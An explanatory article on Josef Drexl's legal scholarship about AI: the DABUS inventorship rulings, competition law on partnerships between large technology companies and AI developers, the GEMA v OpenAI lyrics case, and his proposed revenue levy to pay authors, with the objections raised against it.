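DABUS is Stephen Thaler's AI system, based on artificial neural networks. A team of patent attorneys named it as the inventor in patent applications around the world to show that patent law needed to change. Courts in England and the United States refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, while South Africa granted a patent without examining the application. On 30 July 2021, Judge Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system can be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor" is a word for an agent, like "dishwasher", and that an agent can be a thing. He also noted that machines were already producing patentable results and that nothing in the Australian statute excluded them.

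Kim, Drexl and colleagues answered the judge in September 2021 in *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?*. They pointed out that words like "dishwasher" can also describe tools, and that nobody would name a research tool as the inventor. The judge had relied on legal scholars for his view of what AI could do and had cited no verified example of a machine inventing by itself. An inventor also acquires rights, which an AI system cannot hold because it has no legal capacity. Nor do machines respond to incentives to innovate as people do. Kim, Drexl and colleagues also feared that Thaler could claim everything that other people invented with DABUS, even if they used it only as a tool.

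According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, the ruling was overturned on appeal, and courts in most countries have held that only a natural person can be an inventor.

Some of the group's arguments depended on the technology of 2021. They wrote then that AI worked without special adjustment only on a narrow range of routine tasks, and they rejected the idea that a person could state a goal and leave the rest to the machine. By late 2026, AI models could often complete programming jobs that would take an expert a full day, and they had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The objection about legal capacity does not depend on how capable the machine is. Neither does the question of whether inventions without human input deserve patents at all, which Kim, Drexl and their colleagues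 wanted courts and legislators to answer first. Patents raise prices, so in their view someone would have to show that society gains enough from such patents to make up for the higher prices.

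## Proposals since 2025 on AI partnerships and authors' pay

Drexl's AI papers from 2019 to 2021 were mainly about exclusive rights. Since 2025 he has written more about who finances AI and who profits from it. He has studied contracts between large technology companies and smaller AI developers, and has proposed that AI companies pay a levy to authors.

### Partnerships between technology companies and AI developers

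Training a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and capital. Smaller developers often get these through strategic partnership agreements, in which a large technology company provides money or computing power in return for rights or access. Microsoft has made such agreements with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, and Google with Anthropic. Critics call them "mergers in disguise". Competition authorities have voiced many concerns but rarely intervened. Most terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the concerns are justified.

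In *AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Drexl and Kim (2025) consider one possible harm of partnerships, that a developer releases fewer models under open-source licences, which let other people use and change a model. They ask whether such conduct infringes competition law. Daria Kim is a senior research fellow at the institute and was the first author of the reply to the Australian DABUS ruling.

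Drexl and Kim argue that releasing an AI model openly does not always lead to more innovation. Other firms can build on an open model, and the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties. But the effect on innovation depends largely on which parts of a model the developer makes available, and on what terms. Some companies also practise "open-washing", using a show of openness to strengthen their own position. A developer that keeps control of its model may simply be using an advantage it has earned.

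Drexl and Kim therefore base their standard, which does not require anyone to know which kind of licence is best, on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of competition as a discovery procedure. In Hayek's view, competition reveals knowledge that nobody has in advance. One AI company may give its model away and sell services around it, while another charges for every use. Companies have to try such plans and see how customers respond to learn which will succeed. In *The role and limits of competition law in AI innovation competition* (2025), Drexl and Kim extend this idea to innovation strategies as well as products. For competition to produce this knowledge, developers must be free to choose their own strategy, including how they license their models.

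### A contract that forbids open release

Suppose a start-up wants to publish its model, but a technology company that invests in it and supplies its computing power forbids this in their contract. The company may be doing so because a free model would compete with a service it sells. Drexl and Kim would ask whether the clause unduly restricts the start-up's freedom to follow its own strategy. They would have no objection if the start-up had decided by itself to keep the model closed.

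The word "unduly" is hard to apply. The investor may argue that it would never have paid for a model its rivals could use for free, and that without its money there would be no model to publish. A ban of a few months might be enough to protect the investment, but a permanent ban on all future models would be much harder to defend. An authority would have to see the contract to judge this.

Merger control does little about such a clause. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnerships with Mistral and OpenAI under its merger rules. It found in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral, and in 2025 that its influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. Neither partnership therefore counted as a merger the authority could review further, and both went ahead. Drexl and Kim criticise the decisions because this approach can miss restraints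 on innovation. An investor can forbid a company by contract to release a model even if it doesn't control the company.

It is often unclear how the rest of competition law applies to AI partnerships, and enforcement may come too late. Drexl and Kim therefore call for a reform of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes duties in advance on the largest digital platforms. They also raise the possibility of a new competition law instrument to address the risk that powerful companies exploit smaller firms' dependence on them to restrict those firms' innovation strategies.

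The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, takes the opposite view. It argues in *AI Partnerships and Competition* that partnerships usually help competition because they give start-ups capital, infrastructure and a way to reach customers. ICLE points to new entrants, falling prices and growing rivalry, and warns that wider merger rules would create legal uncertainty and deter useful deals.

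New entrants and falling prices are good evidence that partnerships have not closed the market. They are weaker evidence that a particular clause is harmless, since a developer in a competitive market may still have a contract that keeps it from trying its own plan. But Hayek's argument also applies to regulators. If nobody knows in advance which licence will work, the same is true of partnerships, and an authority that bans a clause may be stopping a useful experiment.

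### GEMA v OpenAI

Drexl's proposal for authors followed a court case about song lyrics. GEMA, a German collecting society, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of protected lyrics when users asked for them. GEMA represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, collecting fees for the use of their works and distributing the money to them.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I largely found for GEMA. It held that the model had memorised the nine lyrics at issue and that this amounted to copying them. The court decided that the exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, did not cover these copies. In *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026) compare the ruling with American litigation over fair use.

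OpenAI decided to appeal the judgment, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the main issue is likely to be whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The High Court in London decided that memorisation does not count as reproduction in a case between the picture agency Getty and the AI company Stability. In *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, the Frankfurt law professor Peukert (2026) also thinks that a model is not an infringing copy of its training material.

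The Munich court confirmed its approach on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports. Later that year an Advocate General, who advises the European Court of Justice, took a more permissive view of training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to persoenlich.com's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he remarked that the text and data mining exception allows developers to train on protected works. He thought that a chatbot's answer could infringe a publisher's rights if it recognisably reused an article's wording, but that the publisher has no exclusive right to the facts. His opinion does not bind the court.

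### Imitation and substitution

Three days after GEMA's victory, Drexl argued at a copyright conference that the law was missing the larger problem. In his slides for the talk, *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, Drexl (2025) distinguishes imitation competition from substitution competition. A publisher competes by imitation if it sells copies of someone else's crime novel, which copyright forbids, and by substitution if it sells the same readers a different crime novel, which copyright allows. Drexl thinks copyright even encourages substitution, because rivals who can't copy a work have to create another one.

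AI developers try to prevent memorisation and have their models generate new content. An AI article may draw readers away from a newspaper without containing a single sentence from it. Even if GEMA wins every appeal, a songwriter will have no claim over a new AI-generated song that replaces hers on a playlist.

Drexl finds other faults in the present law. An injunction first stops developers from using works, which may hold back AI, and can bring authors money only afterwards. Under European case law, a licence fee must bear a reasonable relation to the economic value of the use, and he thinks this limits payment to cases where the output reproduces a work. Copyright also applies country by country, so a company may avoid German law by training its model elsewhere. In the Suno case, the Munich court reportedly applied American law to training in the United States. Finally, licence fees may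 go to publishers and record companies instead of authors, even though these companies increasingly use AI at the authors' expense.

### Four ways to pay authors

Drexl compares four options. The first relies on extended collective licences, which let a collecting society license works by non-members. The other three include a new exception that lets developers use works without permission.

| Option | Who benefits | Does it apply wherever the model was trained? | Main difficulty |
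|---|---|---|---|
| Extended collective licences for existing rights | Whoever holds the rights, often a publisher | Not guaranteed | Authors may receive little |
| Exception for AI development, with payment for that use | Authors | Not guaranteed | Developers may train abroad |
| Exception for AI development, with payment when a company distributes an AI system | Authors | Yes | The payment does not match the use that the exception allows |
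| Separate claim to a share of AI revenue, combined with an exception | Authors | Yes | EU and German law would have to change |

Payment on distribution raises a legal difficulty. The exception allows developers to copy works during training, so payment should compensate for that copying, but a charge on the finished system would depend on its distribution instead. Drexl prefers the separate claim because it does not have to be payment for a use. He calls it "benefit sharing", meaning that AI companies profit from human creativity and should share the proceeds with the people who sustain it.

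### A claim that does not depend on use

Under this proposal, commercial providers and operators of AI systems would pay a share of their revenue when they make AI output possible in the country. They would owe this regardless of where they trained the model or whether the output copied anything. Collecting societies would distribute the money to authors alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, authors could not transfer the claim, so a publisher could not make them sign it away. This avoids a weakness that Drexl found in the data producer's right.

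An author would not need to show that a company had used her work, which would be hard to prove because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. Drexl also thinks, as a matter of principle, that novelists deserve a share whether or not their books went into a model, because they face the same competition from AI novels either way.

The collecting societies would distribute the levy money by raising each ordinary payment by the same percentage. If a society had €100 million in ordinary payouts and received €10 million from the levy, for example, each payment would rise by 10%. A writer due €2,000 would get another €200, and a bestselling author due €50,000 would get another €5,000. A beginner with no ordinary payments yet would get nothing. Drexl would also let the societies spend part of the money on training authors, which could help beginners indirectly.

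Accounts of the plan differ on which payouts would increase. In the slides, Drexl suggests, as an example, increasing payouts during the five years after publication. The Max Planck Society describes a surcharge on payouts over the last five years. A writer whose 20-year-old textbook is still copied in schools would receive nothing extra under the first version but could benefit under the second.

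Drexl returned to the subject in *EU Copyright reform* (2026), published as an institute research paper in May and as a journal article in July. In it, he also argues that the European Commission should preserve incentives for AI development and support the competitiveness of European AI companies.

### Does AI depend on human authors?

Drexl argues that AI companies should accept the levy because they need human works. He warns that models trained on too much AI output will make more and more errors and may eventually collapse.

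Research supports a weaker version of this claim. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and the later models produced nonsense. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if they kept the original human data and added AI output to it. Work in 2025 did not settle the matter. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, in a simplified mathematical setting, that even a small share of AI data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the gloomier forecasts rest on unrealistic conditions and that developers can easily avoid several of the worst outcomes.

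Developers can therefore manage the risk of collapse, at least while they have enough human data. They will still need people to report new events, such as next year's election, because old texts don't cover them. This gives AI companies a reason to pay for new human work, but a weaker reason to pay an author whose work they will never use.

Drexl also appears to contradict himself in the slides. He says that generative AI substitutes for human works, and two pages later that its output cannot substitute for them. The statements are compatible if he uses "substitute" in two senses. A reader may cancel her local newspaper because a chatbot summarises the news for free. The chatbot has replaced the paper for her, but it does not send reporters to council meetings. If enough readers do the same, nobody will report on the council, and the chatbot will have nothing to summarise.

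This argument works well for journalism, where Drexl can also point to the role of the press in a democracy, as he did in his essay on online news. It is weaker for background music in a supermarket, because an AI track may do everything the shop wants without harming democracy. Musicians may still deserve help, but Drexl would need a different argument for it. He leaves open whether the levy should distinguish between professions.

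### Objections to the levy

If copyright allows substitution, it is not obvious why one competitor should pay another for it. Makers of digital cameras did not have to compensate makers of film. Drexl replies that copyright law already contains claims to a share of revenue. EU law, for example, gives journalists part of what their publishers earn from the online use of press articles. But that money comes from the use of particular works, so the example supports sharing revenue more than it supports payment regardless of use. Kreutzer, in *GenKI Position Paper on Remuneration*, also wants compensation, but through a separate mechanism, because he thinks existing copyright law cannot correct the imbalance.

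The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE 2025), a lobby group, denies that there is a loss to make up for. It disputes that AI training undermines rightholders' interests and notes that creators do not live only on payments for the use of their works. EARE was objecting to a draft European Parliament report, but the objection also applies to Drexl's proposal. If illustrators lose half their commissions to AI and playwrights are hardly affected, a flat percentage will still pay both at the same rate.

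In *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, expects compulsory collective schemes to benefit large collecting societies and media companies, with little left for individual creators. Drexl's plan excludes the media companies, but because it adds a percentage to existing payments, authors who already earn the most would still receive the most. ITIF also fears that such schemes would crowd out voluntary licensing deals. The Berlin law professor Katharina de la Durantaye observes that larger rightholders can already earn considerable sums from such deals, while smaller ones cannot yet. She too proposes a levy on AI companies' turnover, but would pay it to rightholders in general.

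Authors may object to the exception that comes with the levy. They can currently reserve their rights against text and data mining. In *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), the German authors' federation Initiative Urheberrecht asks for an opt-in, which would require companies to get authors' consent first and also pay them. Drexl's proposal would pay authors but reduce their power to refuse, at least where the output does not reproduce their work.

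Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar who spoke at the same conference as Drexl, also recommended a levy on AI output. In *Das outputbasierte KI-Grundeinkommen*, Senftleben (2025) calls it a basic income from AI. He compares it with individual licences by how well each pays creators and secures culturally diverse AI systems. He thinks the present opt-out system has no future.

### A household levy for journalism

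Drexl does not think copyright alone can save journalism. He suggests a levy on households, modelled on the contribution German households pay for public broadcasting. Voters would decide each year which press publishers receive the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to meet standards of journalistic quality, respect the constitution and spend a minimum share of its costs on paying journalists. A newspaper that replaced its reporters with AI could lose its funding.

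heise online's *Legal scholars* points out that the idea is not new and that nobody has tried to put it into practice. Letting voters distribute the money keeps the government from rewarding friendly newspapers. But someone still has to decide what counts as quality, and a government that controlled this decision could exclude its critics. Voters may also prefer newspapers that confirm their views, which would do little for the diversity of opinion that Drexl wants.

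### The European Parliament and the German government

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to reform copyright for generative AI. As Peukert reports, the resolution calls for collective licensing agreements in each sector, from which rightholders could opt out. Under the proposal, if an AI company does not fully disclose which works it used, courts should presume that it used a given work unless the company proves otherwise. According to Osborne Clarke, the Parliament also wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage a register of opt-outs and support voluntary licensing.

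This is close to the extended collective licences that Drexl considers and rejects. The presumption would make use easier to prove, but an author would still have no claim if a company showed that it had never used her work. Geiger, Bossi and Di Lazzaro (2026), in *The Voss and Jensen Parliamentary Reports on Copyright and Generative AI*, find some of the parliamentary proposals incompatible with existing EU law. They suggest looking at "permitted but paid" rules, under which companies could use works without permission but would have to pay.

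The German government has since moved closer to Drexl's position. According to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), the government told the Commission that AI providers should pay for generating content in the EU, even if nobody can recognise a protected work in the output. Collecting societies would distribute the money. Unlike Drexl, the government would pay rightholders in general, but only if they release their works for training free of charge. The others would negotiate their own licences.

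Drexl may have influenced this plan, but the similarities do not prove it. Robert Staats of VG Wort, the collecting society for writers, had outlined a similar payment four days before Drexl's talk. The government warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to obtain. It is also unclear whether a levy on content that competes with human works would cover computer code. The Commission plans to present a legislative package in the second quarter of 2027 that will include copyright.
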